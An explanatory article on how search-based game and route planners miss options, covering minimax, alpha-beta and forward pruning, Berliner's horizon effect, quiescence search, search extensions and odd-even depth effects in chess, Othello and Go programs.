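# Selective blind spots in search-based AI planning and how to detect them

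## How a planner searches, and what it means to miss an option

A planner is a program that chooses an action by working out what could follow from each available action. Researchers have studied chess and Go programs most closely, but programs that route robots or solve puzzles work on the same principle. Except in very small problems, a planner cannot follow every possible future to its end, so it examines only some of them. If the futures it leaves out are mostly of one kind, the planner has a selective blind spot. For example, it may correctly work out what an opponent can do to it but miss its own best action.

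The basic design goes back to Claude Shannon's *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950). Shannon estimated that a typical position has about 30 legal moves and that a game lasts about 40 moves by each side, which gives some 10¹²⁰ possible continuations from the opening position. A machine that checked one every microsecond would need more than 10⁹⁰ years to choose its first move. A chess program therefore has to stop searching at some point and estimate how good the positions it has reached are.

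### One small tree

Programmers draw the possible continuations as a tree, with the current position as the root and each branch as a move. A move by one side is called a ply, a word that Marsland (1986), in *A Review of Game-Tree Pruning*, traces to Arthur Samuel's work on checkers. The tree below is Marsland's example with simpler labels. The planner can play A or B, the opponent has two replies to each, and the planner then chooses between two moves. Marsland gives only the ply-3 scores; the ply-2 scores are added here for illustration.

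| Planner's move (ply 1) | Opponent's reply (ply 2) | Score if the search stops after ply 2 | Scores after the planner's next moves (ply 3) | Best of the ply-3 scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | a1 | 2 | 5, 4 | 5 |
| A | a2 | 3 | 6, 1 | 6 |
| B | b1 | 6 | 9, 7 | 9 |
| B | b2 | 3 | 3, 2 | 3 |

The scores are static evaluations, which rate a position without searching further. Here they are always from the planner's side, so a high score is good for the planner. Shannon's illustrative formula for chess counts material (9 for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight, 1 for a pawn), takes off half a point for each doubled, backward or isolated pawn, adds a tenth of a point for each legal move, and subtracts the same sum for the other side. He warned that such a formula is meaningful only in quiet positions. Halfway through an exchange of queens, for example, one side is a queen ahead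 for one ply, so a count taken then is useless.

Minimax is the rule that turns the bottom row into a choice. It works backwards and assumes that each side picks what is best for itself. After A and a1 the planner would take 5 over 4; after A and a2 it would take 6 over 1. The opponent wants the planner's score low and so answers A with a1, which makes A worth 5. By the same steps B is worth 3, because the opponent answers with b2. The planner plays A, and the root is worth 5. In one line, with f for the static evaluation:

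value of the root = max (ply 1) of min (ply 2) of max (ply 3) of f

The principal variation is the line of play from the root to the single evaluation that determined the root's value (here A, a1, then the move worth 5). It is the search's prediction of how the game will go if both sides play well.

The depth limit in this example is three plies. The search stops at a point called the horizon, and threats or gains just beyond it cause errors known as the horizon effect.

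When plies are counted from the root, the planner's own moves are plies 1, 3 and 5 and the opponent's are plies 2, 4 and 6. The literature has no common convention, so a reader can mistake a claim about "even plies" for its opposite. *Research Re*, Plaat's (1996) doctoral thesis on minimax search, numbers the root 0, so the planner moves at the even levels. Marsland counts depth down to 0 at the horizon. The planner then moves at depths 3 and 1 of a three-ply search but at depths 4 and 2 of a four-ply search, so a reader cannot tell whose turn it is at an even depth without knowing the search's planned depth. Shannon uses "move" to mean one move by each side, so his three-move search is six plies deep.

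Most game programs use iterative deepening, which means they search one ply deep, then start over and search two plies deep, then three, until time runs out. Suppose the static evaluation right after ply 1 is 1 for A and 4 for B. The one-ply search picks B. The two-ply search also picks B, since the opponent can hold A to 2 and B to 3. Only the three-ply search switches to A. A planner that ran out of time after the two-ply search would play B without finding the 5.

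The early rounds take little time because the tree grows so fast with depth. Marsland measured an average overhead of about 5 per cent, and with a table of the best moves from the previous round, the whole series often takes less time than one direct search. The method assumes, as Plaat states explicitly, that a shallow search approximates a deeper one well, which is usually true but isn't in this tree.

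### Skipping branches with proof and without it

Plaat calculates that a chess program that examined every move would reach a depth of only five or six plies under tournament rules (40 moves in two hours), assuming it evaluates a million positions a second and each position has about 35 moves. Real programs search deeper by skipping branches, so which options they miss depends on how they decide what to skip.

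Alpha-beta is the standard method of skipping branches safely. It tracks two numbers through the search: alpha, the score the planner has already secured elsewhere in the tree, and beta, the score the opponent can already hold the planner to. In the small tree, the search finishes a1 and finds 5, so the opponent can hold A to 5. It then turns to a2 and finds a continuation worth 6. It can skip the other continuation after a2, because a2 would give the planner at least 6 and the opponent can choose a1 instead.

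The skipped position scores 1. If it scored any other number x, a2 would be worth the larger of 6 and x, which is at least 6. A is worth the smaller of 5 and a2's value, so it would still be worth 5, and the root's value would not change. The same reasoning covers every cut that alpha-beta makes, so it returns exactly the value that full minimax returns. Hsu (2012), in *α-β Pruning*, classes it among the exact algorithms, where a mathematical proof guarantees that the missing branches do not hold the solution. This kind of pruning is also commonly called sound pruning.

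How much alpha-beta saves depends on the order of the moves. In the order of the table it evaluates seven of the eight bottom positions. Had it tried b2 before b1, it would have found that B is worth at most 3, less than the 5 already in hand, and dropped b1 altogether, for a total of five. Five is also the minimum. Donald Knuth and Ronald Moore proved in 1975 that with w moves in every position and a depth of d plies, any method must evaluate at least

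w^⌈d/2⌉ + w^⌊d/2⌋ − 1

bottom positions, where the brackets round d/2 up and down. With 35 moves and six plies that comes to 85,749 positions in place of about 1.8 billion. In the best case a program can search twice as deep for the same work.

Alpha-beta is guaranteed to match full minimax only when both search to the same depth and use the same evaluation. It therefore repeats any mistake that minimax would make under those conditions, without adding new ones. On the small tree, both return B when they search to two plies.

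Forward pruning skips or shortens branches that a rule of thumb rates as poor, without proving that they can't affect the choice of move. For example, a rule might discard any first move whose static evaluation is three points or more below the best. A scores 1 and B scores 4, so this rule discards A, and the planner plays B however deep it then searches. Plaat notes that a program of this type will not return to a discarded move in later rounds unless the score drops drastically, so extra time may not correct the error.

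Shannon described both approaches for chess in 1950. His Type A program examines every move to a fixed depth. His Type B program examines only selected moves and follows forcing lines until the position settles down. He thought Type A would be slow and weak, because searching three moves by each side would take about a billion evaluations, or more than 16 minutes per move even under optimistic assumptions about the hardware. But he warned that Type B's preliminary screening should not eliminate moves that "merely look bad at first sight", such as one that leaves a piece open to capture, because such moves are often very strong. The screening he sketched kept all of the machine's possible first moves and became stricter further down the tree. It gave high marks to checks, captures, attacks and developing moves (those that bring a piece into play), medium marks to defensive moves, and low marks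 to everything else.

Later programs were often stricter. According to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Type B Strategy*, Alex Bernstein's program kept seven moves at each of four plies, and the Kotok-McCarthy program kept four at the first ply, three at the second and one from the fifth. In a position with about 30 legal moves, keeping four at the first ply leaves about 26 of the planner's own options unexamined. Marsland called forward pruning error-prone and advised against most forms of it. In the early 1970s, faster machines running alpha-beta displaced the old Type B programs.

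Selective search nevertheless returned. Most chess programs today are closer to Type A, with a good deal of selectivity added. In Go, Monte Carlo tree search became the dominant method from 2006. It samples continuations, while minimax would try them all. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2020) describes it as deliberately missing moves, yet working much better in Go than minimax had. Leaving moves out can therefore improve a search. Less computation on poor moves leaves more for good ones, and the added depth can outweigh the occasional missed good move.

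### Planning without an opponent

A robot finding a route or a program solving a sliding-tile puzzle has no opponent, so its search tree contains only its own actions. It looks for the sequence with the lowest total cost. When it has to stop early, it adds an estimate of the remaining cost, which serves the same purpose as static evaluation in chess.

Suppose a robot has two routes to its charger. The three steps on the left route take 4, 1 and 1 minutes, for a total of 6, and the three on the right take 2, 2 and 5, for a total of 9. A search that stops after two steps and estimates 2 minutes for the rest of either route gets 7 for the left and 6 for the right, so it sends the robot along the slower route. A rule that discarded any first step longer than 3 minutes would also send the robot right, however many steps ahead the search looked.

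Some algorithms for this kind of problem, including A\*, the best known, guarantee the lowest-cost plan if their estimate never exceeds the true remaining cost and they have enough time and memory to finish. Planners that must act before they finish lose this guarantee. Plaat counts iterative deepening and real-time search among the ideas that game programs and single-agent planners have come to share, and the two kinds of program also have much the same limits.

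### When a missed option counts as an omission

The size of a miss is the value it gave away. If V(a) is the true value of an action, that is, the result it leads to when every later choice is the best one, and a\* is the best action available, then choosing a costs

V(a\*) − V(a)

If we take the small tree's ply-3 scores as true, the loss from playing B is 5 − 3 = 2. For the robot, lower numbers are better, so the subtraction is reversed and the loss from the miss is 3. Picking a different action of equal value does not count as a miss.

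Strictly speaking, the "true value" of a chess position can only be a win, a draw or a loss. Shannon remarked that to a perfect player, the smallest winning advantage is as good as mate in one. On that scale, a program can give away a rook without lowering the position's value, as long as the position is still a win. Evaluation points give a finer scale, but they come from another program's search and include that program's errors.

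A planner can fail to choose its best action for three quite different reasons, and the small tree can illustrate them all:

- It never examined the action, as when the rule of thumb discarded A.
- It examined the action too shallowly, as when the search stopped at ply 2 and put A at 2.
- It examined the action far enough and the evaluation misjudged what it found. If the static evaluation had given 2 to both positions after a1, instead of 5 and 4, a full three-ply search would have preferred B by 3 to 2.

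A planner's search misses an option only when it never examines the option or examines it too shallowly. If the planner searches deeply enough but still misjudges the option, the fault lies in its evaluation, which is what needs improving.

Shallow search and misjudgement are not fully distinct, because evaluation and search can substitute for each other. In the matchstick game Nim, a simple calculation identifies exactly which positions are lost, so a Nim program needs to look only one ply ahead. Plaat describes a heuristic evaluation as an attempt to collapse part of the look-ahead into a single number. On that view, every error at ply 2 is both an inaccurate evaluation and a failure to search ply 3. A workable test is to hold the evaluation fixed and count the error as an omission if more search would have changed the planner's choice.

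The effect of a missing move also depends on whose move it is. If the search misses one of the planner's own moves, it takes the maximum over fewer numbers, so the position's value can fall but not rise. Missing one of the opponent's moves has the opposite effect. Without the continuation worth 5 after a1, the value of A drops to 4, which is wrong but harmless because A still beats B. Without the reply b2, the value of B rises from 3 to 9, so the planner chooses B and the opponent replies with b2. The planner loses 2 points here too, because it overrated B. This mistake isn't an omission, since the search examined A in full and valued it correctly.

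A blind spot is a class of situations, describable in advance, in which a planner repeatedly misses options. A single omission may be bad luck, such as the search running out of time one round too early. If a program's screening rule discards moves that leave a piece open to capture, the positions where such a move is best form a blind spot. A blind spot is selective if it affects one kind of move and spares another, especially if it hides the planner's own options but not the opponent's threats. The two-ply search of the small tree is selective in this way. It includes every reply the opponent can make but none of the planner's follow-ups, so it correctly values B at 3 but values A at 2 instead of 5, because A's advantage appears only at ply 3.

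When a program overlooks one of its own options, the error is hard to notice from the outside, because the game continues from a somewhat worse position and the score sheet lists only the moves that were played. An overlooked threat is easier to notice because a competent opponent will carry it out.

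## Threats and gains beyond the search depth

Programmers had noticed odd behaviour at the search horizon since the 1950s, but the problem had no name until Hans Berliner (1973) called it the horizon effect in *Some Necessary Conditions for a Master Chess Program*. He attributed it to an interaction between the static evaluation and the rule that stops the search. His doctoral thesis, *Chess as Problem Solving* (Berliner, 1974), described two forms of the effect.

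Both forms arise because the program judges a line of play only by its last position, so a loss or gain that comes one ply later doesn't count. Postponing a loss past that position therefore scores as well as preventing it, which Berliner called the negative horizon effect. The program also prefers a smaller gain that it can complete within the search depth to a larger one that comes later, which is the positive horizon effect.

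### A loss pushed out of sight

Suppose a planner searches four plies deep, and its bishop is about to be trapped with no way to save it. The planner can make an ordinary move and lose the bishop, or it can first offer a pawn that the opponent has to take.

| Ply | Ordinary move | Pawn offered first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Planner makes any move | Planner offers a pawn |
| 2 | Opponent closes the trap | Opponent takes the pawn (−1) |
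| 3 | Planner makes any move | Planner makes any move |
| 4 | Opponent takes the bishop (−3) | Opponent closes the trap |
| 5 | | Planner makes any move |
| 6 | | Opponent takes the bishop (−3) |
| Score after ply 4 | −3 | −1 |
| True result | −3 | −4 |

The search compares −1 with −3, so the planner gives up the pawn. It still loses the bishop and ends up one point worse off.

On its next turn the planner searches again and finds the loss of the bishop at ply 4 again. Sacrificing a second pawn pushes that loss beyond the search depth, so the planner reports a total of −2 when the true total is −5. Robert Hyatt, who wrote the chess programs Cray Blitz and Crafty, recalls such games from early computer tournaments in *Re: What is horizon effect?* (2006). In one, a program had won a piece and had to give it back. It gave up one pawn after another to delay this, until it had no pawns left, and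 then lost the piece as well.

Delaying the capture beyond the search depth takes more pawns as the search gets deeper. In the example, n pawns postpone the capture to ply 4 + 2n. Hiding it from a six-ply search takes two pawns, and hiding it from an eight-ply search takes three, which together are worth as much as the bishop. A ten-ply search would require four, so the planner accepts the loss of the bishop. This agrees with McCracken's report to other programmers in *Horizon Effects in modern chess programs?* (1995) that he found it hard to construct a sensible position that would fool a search of eight to ten plies in this way.

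However, a more valuable piece justifies a longer delay. The Chessprogramming wiki's *Horizon Effect* quotes an example that Marsland based on a study by Hermann Kaindl. Black is bound to lose the queen, but can put four pawns in the way of White's bishop, one after another. Each pawn and its capture take two plies. After eight plies the queen is still on the board, so a program with a simple evaluation treats the queen as saved by the loss of four pawns.

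Berliner's own example needs a search of only three plies. *Darkness on the Horizon (1)* (Friedel, 2020), a translation of a 1983 magazine article, gives the moves in modern notation. A pawn is attacking White's bishop on a4. If the bishop retreats to b3, Black traps it by pushing another pawn to c4. White's program therefore tries 1.e5, which attacks a knight. If Black takes the bishop, White takes the knight and material stays level, so Black takes the pawn on e5 instead. The bishop then goes to b3, which is the last ply of the search. No capture wins the bishop at that point, so the program scores the bishop as saved and only a pawn as lost.

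A move later the threat of c4 is still there, and the program gives up a rook for a bishop to push the threat past its search depth again. Berliner had seen programs go on like this for five or six moves and turn a clear lead into a hopeless position.

Such errors affect the choice of move more often than the number of misjudged positions would suggest. Brian Sheppard, whose company sold the Scrabble program Maven, explained why in his answer to McCracken. Every score is the sum of a true value and an error, and the search picks the highest sum from thousands of lines, so the chosen line may rank first because of a large error in its favour. A full search will find a delaying move if there is one anywhere in the tree.

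### A gain taken too soon

A four-ply search can also miss a gain. Suppose the planner can capture a pawn immediately, for a true gain of 1. It could instead make two quiet moves, at plies 1 and 3, and win a bishop worth 3 at ply 5, which the opponent can't prevent. Capturing the pawn opens an escape route for the bishop, so the planner can't win both. The search scores the capture +1 and the preparation 0, because the preparation hasn't won any material by ply 4. The planner therefore takes the pawn and forgoes 2 points.

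Berliner's clearest case is an endgame in which White has a bishop, a knight and a pawn two steps from promotion. A three-ply search finds that White can come out ahead by pushing the pawn immediately, because Black must give up a knight for it or allow a new queen. But if Black gives up the knight, White must force mate with only a bishop and a knight, which is very difficult. White would do better to move the bishop first to e5 and then to d4. Black cannot prevent this, and White gets the queen without letting Black trade the knight for the pawn. The program doesn't count this gain because it lies beyond the third ply. Berliner compared the pawn to money in the bank, which the program should not spend before it has looked at all the ways of spending it.

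In another of Berliner's positions, White can open a file (a column of the board) by exchanging pawns and then place a rook on it. This takes three plies, so Black's reply, a rook on the same file, comes at ply 4, beyond the reach of the search. The correct order is to place the rook first and open the file later, since Black can't stop White from opening it. But in this order Black's rook arrives at ply 2, within the search, and the position scores lower. The program is therefore comparing one plan before Black's reply with the other after it. Human players learn not to open a file before they are ready to use it, but Berliner thought this rule would be very hard to program, because even good players misjudge when they are ready.

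### Which form hides what

The planner misses a threat in the negative form and an option of its own in the positive form. The scores from the two examples show where each mistake lies.

| Form | Chosen move: score at ply 4 | Chosen move: true result | Better move: score at ply 4 | Better move: true result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | −1 | −4 | −3 | −3 |
| Positive | +1 | +1 | 0 | +3 |

In the negative example, the search valued the better move correctly but overrated the one it chose. In the positive example, it valued the chosen move correctly but underrated the better one, so only the positive example is an omission as defined earlier.

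The two errors therefore need different tests. For the negative form, a tester can follow the chosen line and search a few plies further. The score falls from −1 to −4, which exposes the mistake even if the tester doesn't know what the planner should have played. The same test finds nothing wrong in the positive example, because the captured pawn really is worth +1. To find that error, the tester has to play the quiet move and search from the resulting position. A four-ply search from there reaches ply 5 and returns +3. A tester who doesn't know which quiet move to try may have to repeat this for every legal move, which is much more work.

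Berliner's labels don't match this distinction exactly. He also counted as positive a case in which a five-ply search manoeuvres a knight to a good central square on the last ply, although a pawn will drive it away on the next. The search overrates the move, and following the sequence a little further reveals the error.

A single position can also contain both errors. Friedel describes an endgame he played against a commercial chess computer in 1983. The computer's knight was stuck in the corner, but the computer could have won by abandoning it and marching its king up to support its pawns. Friedel moved his king one square away from the knight. The computer's search then showed that the king march would lose the knight, so it gave up a pawn to delay the loss, and soon a second pawn, after which the game was a draw. It had overrated the pawn moves and underrated the king march. According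 to Friedel, if his king had stayed next to the knight, the computer would have found that the knight was lost whatever it did, and would have won easily. An opponent who understands the horizon effect can therefore cause it deliberately.

### Quiescence search

Shannon warned that a material count means little halfway through an exchange. The oldest general remedy is therefore to stop the search only at quiet positions. A quiescence search does this by continuing from the last ply of the normal search, usually with captures only, until no worthwhile capture is left.

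Neither side has to capture, and the rule must allow for this. Beal (1999), in *The Nature of Minimax Search*, gives the example of a white knight that can take a pawn but would then be lost to a bishop. If White had to capture, the quiescence search would return −2 for a position in which nothing is wrong. The side to move may therefore "stand pat", that is, decline all captures and accept the static evaluation. With f as before, and with the planner to move, the value of a position p is

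Q(p) = max( f(p), the highest Q among the positions after each capture )

When the opponent is to move, the minimum takes the place of the maximum.

Adding a quiescence search to the four-ply searches above fixes one example but not the other. In the positive example, the quiescence search now reaches the bishop's capture at ply 5, so the preparation scores +3 and the planner chooses it. But if the preparation takes three quiet moves instead of two, the four-ply search stops before the third. A quiescence search limited to captures can follow an exchange to its end, but it can't find the missing quiet move. Since no capture is available yet, the preparation scores 0 and the planner takes the pawn as before.

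In the negative example, the search still returns −1. After ply 4 it is the planner's turn, no capture helps, and the planner stands pat. Standing pat assumes that the side to move has a quiet move that keeps the position at its current value. This is usually true, but not when a piece is trapped. The quiescence search also misses the loss of the bishop in Berliner's example, because the move that traps it, c4, is not a capture.

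In his reply to McCracken, Sheppard gave several reasons not to add quiet moves to a quiescence search. The search may explode in size, and finding the right moves to add takes time. The best defence against a tactical threat is also often a quiet move, so a search that includes quiet attacking moves must consider all the opponent's replies, or it will overrate the attacks. Sheppard also thought that a quiescence search needs to prevent only the loss of material, and that misjudging a position by a few hundredths of a pawn does no harm. By that standard, programmers have little reason to fix errors like the rook that opens its file too early.

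Beal found a way to include more moves without listing them by hand. He ran one quiescence search inside another, and in each he compared real moves with the option of passing. (The section on pruning rules that guess explains other uses of passing.) The inner search follows captures. The outer search scores positions by the result of the inner one. Besides captures, it picks out checks, attacks on pieces, defences and blocks, and it keeps only about four moves per position.

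Beal tested the method, with an added ability to recognise checkmate, on 300 exercises from a 1945 book by Reinfeld. It solved 276. Belle, a chess machine with special hardware, had solved 273 with three minutes for each position, and Beal estimated that his program could match this with a fifteenth of the effort. The exercises are tactical, though, so the result shows that the method finds combinations but is much weaker evidence of how it handles slow preparation. Beal wrote that the method had distinctive weaknesses.

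Berliner wanted to go further and remove the boundary between the normal search and the quiescence search. If both followed the same rules, he argued, a program could gain nothing by shifting a problem from one to the other. Alternatively, the program could keep a description of every loss it had found, such as "the pawn move to c4 traps the bishop", and check for that loss at the end of each line. He didn't think this would fix the positive form. That requires recognizing that a gain the program has found may be available later on better terms, which he saw as more a matter of chess knowledge than of search.

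### Search extensions

Extensions search selected lines past the normal depth. An early version, in Richard Greenblatt's 1967 program, searched each new principal variation two plies further to check that its advantage lasted. In the worked example, this exposes the pawn offer, because the extended line reaches ply 6 and scores −4. But if the planner offers two pawns, at plies 1 and 3, the bishop is not lost until ply 8. The extended line ends before then and scores −2, which the planner prefers to −3. Berliner concluded that moving the horizon back was not enough, since the method could deal only with threats that take a single move.

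Check extensions deal with a common way of delaying a loss. A player about to lose the queen can give check, and the opponent must respond before taking the queen. Each check and its reply use up two plies. Hyatt describes searching one ply deeper for each check so that the search can reach the capture. The same extension helps a planner find its own mating attacks when they consist of checks. However, k checks postpone the loss by 2k plies and deepen the search by only k, so a long enough series can still hide the loss.

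Recapture extensions do the same for exchanges. The player about to lose the queen might take a bishop with a rook, threatening the other side's queen and forcing a recapture. Extending the search at the recapture keeps the exchange from using up two full plies. Muller (2006), replying in the same forum thread as Hyatt, proposed combining this with a separate allowance of plies for each side. A player who delays then uses up only their own allowance, leaving the opponent enough depth to carry out the threat.

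Neither extension applies to the pawn offer in the worked example, because the planner's pawn move doesn't give check and the opponent's capture of the pawn isn't a recapture. The extensions also don't cover the delays that worried McCracken, in which a player chases a valuable piece with quiet moves while an attack builds up elsewhere. Such moves may lose no material, so the material lost by delaying never exceeds the loss that the delay hides. McCracken admitted that he had trouble constructing examples, but Sheppard replied that such errors do occur, especially against strong human players who try to induce them.

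Singular extensions can apply to any type of move. David Eppstein's UC Irvine lecture notes *Which nodes to search?* (1997) describe the rule as searching a move more deeply if it is much better than all the others in the position. IBM's chess machine Deep Blue or its predecessors used this rule. It suits long forced lines, in which one side has only one good reply at each step. When the best programs searched about five plies, Berliner described one such line, a 19-ply mating attack that begins with a queen sacrifice.

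But the rule extends a move only if it already stands out. In the positive example, the quiet preparation scores 0 after four plies, like any other harmless move, and the pawn capture scores higher. If the rule extends any move there, it extends the capture. The preparation is the planner's best option, but it gets no extra depth because its advantage hasn't appeared yet.

Programmers can't solve this by extending every move by a full ply, because the search would never end. The UC Irvine notes describe a safeguard in which the program counts depth in twenty-fourths of a ply and keeps every extension below 24, so each move uses up some depth. With an extension of 12, for example, a move uses half a ply. The programmer still has to decide which kinds of moves to extend, and the search follows other moves only to the normal horizon.

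### Hyatt and Ban on speed

In 1998 a user of the Computer Chess Club, an online forum, asked what to do about the horizon effect. In the part of the exchange preserved on the Chessprogramming wiki, Hyatt replied that there wasn't much one could do. He said the effect appears whenever a search stops in a position that isn't quiet, and that every program suffers from it. His remedy was to "just get faster", followed by a smiley.

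Amir Ban, co-author of the chess program Junior, disagreed. In his view, exposure to horizon effects usually limits a program's strength more than its search depth does. He accepted that no program could overcome the effect entirely, but thought that limiting the damage should still come first. He called searching deeper in general a poor way to do this and "not very effective either".

Hyatt and Ban disagreed less than this suggests. In his 2006 posts, Hyatt recommended check and recapture extensions, and said that both these and greater depth had made the effect less visible than in the 1970s. He maintained only that extensions could not eliminate it, and Ban had never claimed they could. The two still disagreed about how a programmer should divide effort between speed and selectivity.

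Sheppard supports Hyatt's view, calling deeper search the only known reliable remedy for evaluation errors. The pawn offers also support it, because once the search reaches ten plies, the pawns given up to delay the bishop's loss are worth more than the bishop. Friedel describes an endgame that Black wins easily by giving up a rook. Programs of the early 1980s could give away four pawns to save the rook and then only draw, while a 2020 program finds a forced mate in a second or two. But newer programs also have better extensions and evaluations, so the comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from speed.

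Ban's side can cite Beal's result, in which a better choice of moves matched Belle with far less computation. Searching deeper also has no natural stopping point when the delay loses nothing, or when a gain needs one more quiet move than the search can reach. *Suggested chess experiment* (Arsenault, 1999) cites published experiments by Hyatt and others in which deeper searches kept finding new best moves at a seemingly constant rate up to 14 plies. An extra ply was therefore still useful at that depth, as Hyatt would expect, but each new best move was also one that the search one ply shallower had not chosen.

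## Why odd and even search depths see different things

Each extra ply adds a move for only one side. A search to an odd depth ends with the planner's move, so the planner has had one more move than the opponent and the search tends to be optimistic. At even depths, both sides have had the same number of moves but the opponent has moved last, so the search tends to be pessimistic. A change in scores or choices that depends on whether the depth is odd or even is called a parity effect.

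If the side to move in every position has at least one move that doesn't worsen its static evaluation, an extra ply for the planner can't lower any root action's value, and an extra ply for the opponent can't raise it. Each action's value therefore falls or stays the same from one ply to two, and rises or stays the same from two to three. Most chess positions meet this condition. The main exception is zugzwang, in which every legal move harms the side to move.

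### Three actions at three depths

The table shows what minimax returns for three root actions when the search stops after one, two or three plies.

| Action | One ply | Two plies | Three plies |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | −1 | +5 |
| B | +1 | 0 | +1 |
| C | +3 | −4 | −2 |
| Search chooses | C | B | A |

C could be a capture that wins a bishop but loses a more valuable piece to the reply. The two-ply search includes that reply and drops C. The opponent's best reply to A leaves the planner a point down, so the search prefers B. But it stops before the planner's next move, which can reach at least +5 after any reply to A. If the three-ply values are the true ones, playing B gives away 4 points.

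The one-ply search overrates C by 5 points and underrates A by 5. Correcting only C's score would have made it choose B instead of A. A's score of +5 may also be wrong, because it depends on a planner's move that the opponent hasn't yet had a chance to answer, just as C's +3 did. Only a fourth ply can test it.

From two plies to three, all three values rise, A by 6 points, B by 1 and C by 2. If they had all risen by the same amount, B would still have had the highest value. A program's scores can therefore alternate from depth to depth without affecting the moves it plays.

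### Alternating scores in chess, Othello and Go

For example, *Alternating scores during ID*, by micron, lists the scores that micron's chess program Spandrel gave the opening position at depths 1 to 20. The first six, in pawns, are 0.28, 0.00, 0.24, 0.04, 0.24 and 0.04. Over all 20 depths, the odd depths average 0.23 and the even depths 0.07. The gap narrows with depth from about a quarter of a pawn to about an eighth, and the only consecutive depths with equal scores are 15 and 16. Spandrel's preferred first move changed only at depths 9, 11 and 13, and never changed back to an earlier choice.

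In *Asymmetrical evaluation*, another programmer, lauriet, posted a position in which the choice of move was less steady and asked whether the alternation between odd and even depths was a bug. The scores were between −0.16 and −0.23 at depths 1, 3, 5 and 7, and between −0.57 and −0.65 at depths 2, 4 and 6. The program chose to move a piece from a6 to a2 at depths 4, 5 and 6, dropped that move at depth 7, returned to it at depth 8 and dropped it again at depth 9.

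Lauriet also asked why the quiescence search, which can end on either side's move, didn't even out the scores. Pawel Koziol, another programmer, suggested counting how often the first ply of the quiescence search fails to improve on the static evaluation. When that happens, the side to move stands pat and the line ends where the main search stopped.

The effect is stronger in Othello and Go because each move changes the count of pieces on the board. An Othello move adds a disc and turns over at least one of the opponent's. From the starting position, the first move changes the count from 2–2 to 4–1, and the reply can level it at 3–3. In *odd-even effect*, Shawul posted the output of an Othello program that evaluated positions by counting discs. Its score was level at every even depth from 2 to 20 and showed a lead of one to five discs at the odd depths. The score of his Go program, which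 counted stones on a 9×9 board, alternated between level and one stone ahead up to depth 5, then stayed one stone ahead up to depth 12.

Part of this comes from the crude evaluation. Another programmer told Shawul that a disc count is a very weak guide in Othello, since the opponent can flip most discs back. But Kenneth Sloan reported a similar problem with an Othello program whose evaluation had several terms, some of which depended heavily on whose turn it was. When several root moves were close in value, the program's choice could switch at every new depth.

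### Decision oscillation

A program's choice can alternate even if its evaluation contains no information. Levene and Fenner (2023), in *The phenomenon of decision oscillation*, proved this for a search that gives each final position an independent random whole number from 1 to α, all equally likely. Beal and a colleague had earlier found that a chess program using random scores played better the deeper it searched. A likely reason is that random scores reward mobility. A side with more moves has more random numbers to choose from, so the best of them tends to be better.

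In the simplest version of Levene and Fenner's model, the planner chooses between two actions. Every position after the first action has b₁ legal moves, and every position after the second has b₂, which is smaller. The search examines every legal move to a fixed depth.

Let x be the probability that a position scores at most some number i. If the planner chooses among b such positions, the best scores at most i only if all of them do, which has probability xᵇ, so it exceeds i with probability 1 − xᵇ. When the opponent chooses, the same formula holds with "at most" and "exceeds" exchanged. Each ply up the tree therefore replaces x with 1 − xᵇ.

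One value of x stays the same under this rule, namely the solution of

1 − xᵇ = x

which is about 0.618 for two moves per position and 0.682 for three. Repeated plies drive every other starting value towards 0 or 1. As the depth grows, the score of each action therefore becomes almost certain, although the final positions are random. With scores from 1 to 100, the formula gives these results:

| Search depth | Action with three moves per position | Action with two moves per position |
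|---|---|---|
| Large and odd | 69 | 62 |
| Large and even | 32 | 39 |

The side that makes the last choice benefits from the branch with more moves. This is the planner at odd depths and the opponent at even depths. Levene and Fenner proved that, at large enough depths, the planner is more likely to choose the action with more moves if the depth is odd, and the other action if it is even. Their proof also requires α to be large enough for a score to separate the two actions. They count one ply fewer than the search depth, so the "even" case in their theorem is an odd-depth search.

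The theorem covers only large depths, but in this example the alternation starts immediately. If ties are rare enough to ignore, the planner chooses the action with three moves per position 50 per cent of the time at a depth of one ply, 40 per cent at two and about 56 per cent at three.

The result doesn't depend on the scale of the scores, because any rescaling that keeps their order leaves minimax's choice unchanged. It also holds under some changes to the random distribution. But it assumes that scores are independent, and in real evaluations they aren't, since two positions that differ by one move share nearly all their pieces and usually have similar scores. Levene and Fenner accept that this might eliminate the oscillation. The number of legal moves also varies within a real game tree. They had found earlier that minimax is more likely to choose an action that, at every level, gives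 the opponent fewer choices and the planner more.

They leave open whether decision oscillation is related to the alternating scores of real programs. A simpler explanation in Spandrel's case is that an extra move usually improves the position of the side that makes it.

### What programmers do about it

The usual remedy is to add a small bonus to the static evaluation for the side whose turn it is. Coulom (1997), in *PROG*, set this bonus to half the gap between the odd and even scores. The bonus lowers the scores of odd-depth searches, which end with the opponent to move, and equally raises those of even-depth searches, which end with the planner to move, which closes the gap. His program, The Crazy Bishop, then gave the opening position the same final score at each depth from 1 to 7.

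No single bonus fits every position. Koziol recommended about 0.10 pawns in the middlegame and 0.05 in the endgame. Coulom doubted that the bonus would work in zugzwang or when a move is forced, and according to the Chessprogramming wiki, it can do harm in endgames. Hyatt replied to Coulom that the last move of a line sometimes brings a piece into play and sometimes retreats one, so the right correction varies from line to line.

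The bonus also can't recover a missed action if every line ends after the same number of plies, because it then adds the same amount to every final position. In the three-action example, a bonus of 2 raises the two-ply values to +1, +2 and −2, and the search still chooses B.

The odd-even alternation can affect which action the planner chooses when extensions make some lines longer than others. A one-ply extension can turn a line that ends on the opponent's move into one that ends on the planner's. At Spandrel's shallow depths, that could make one of two equal actions look about a quarter of a pawn better. Coulom introduced his bonus to prevent such unfair comparisons. Mixing line lengths makes the alternation less noticeable, as a reply to lauriet explained, but doesn't remove it. Hyatt's program Crafty used many extensions, and its scores at the first four depths were still 0.000, −0.174,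 0.000 and −0.174.

Another remedy is to deepen the search two plies at a time, so that the program compares only odd depths or only even ones. Sloan's Othello program searched to depths 2, 4, 6 and so on. Hyatt (1996), in *Odd ply versus even ply searches*, recalled that Tony Scherzer's chess program BeBe used only odd depths because he wanted aggressive play. A side that gets four moves to the opponent's three will find more attacks worth trying, whereas if both sides get the same number, the opponent parries each threat and the search chooses more conservative moves.

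Adding a ply also increases the computation by a smaller factor when it makes the depth even. By Knuth and Moore's formula, with 35 moves in each position, going from five plies to six about doubles the minimum number of evaluations, while going from six to seven multiplies it by 18.

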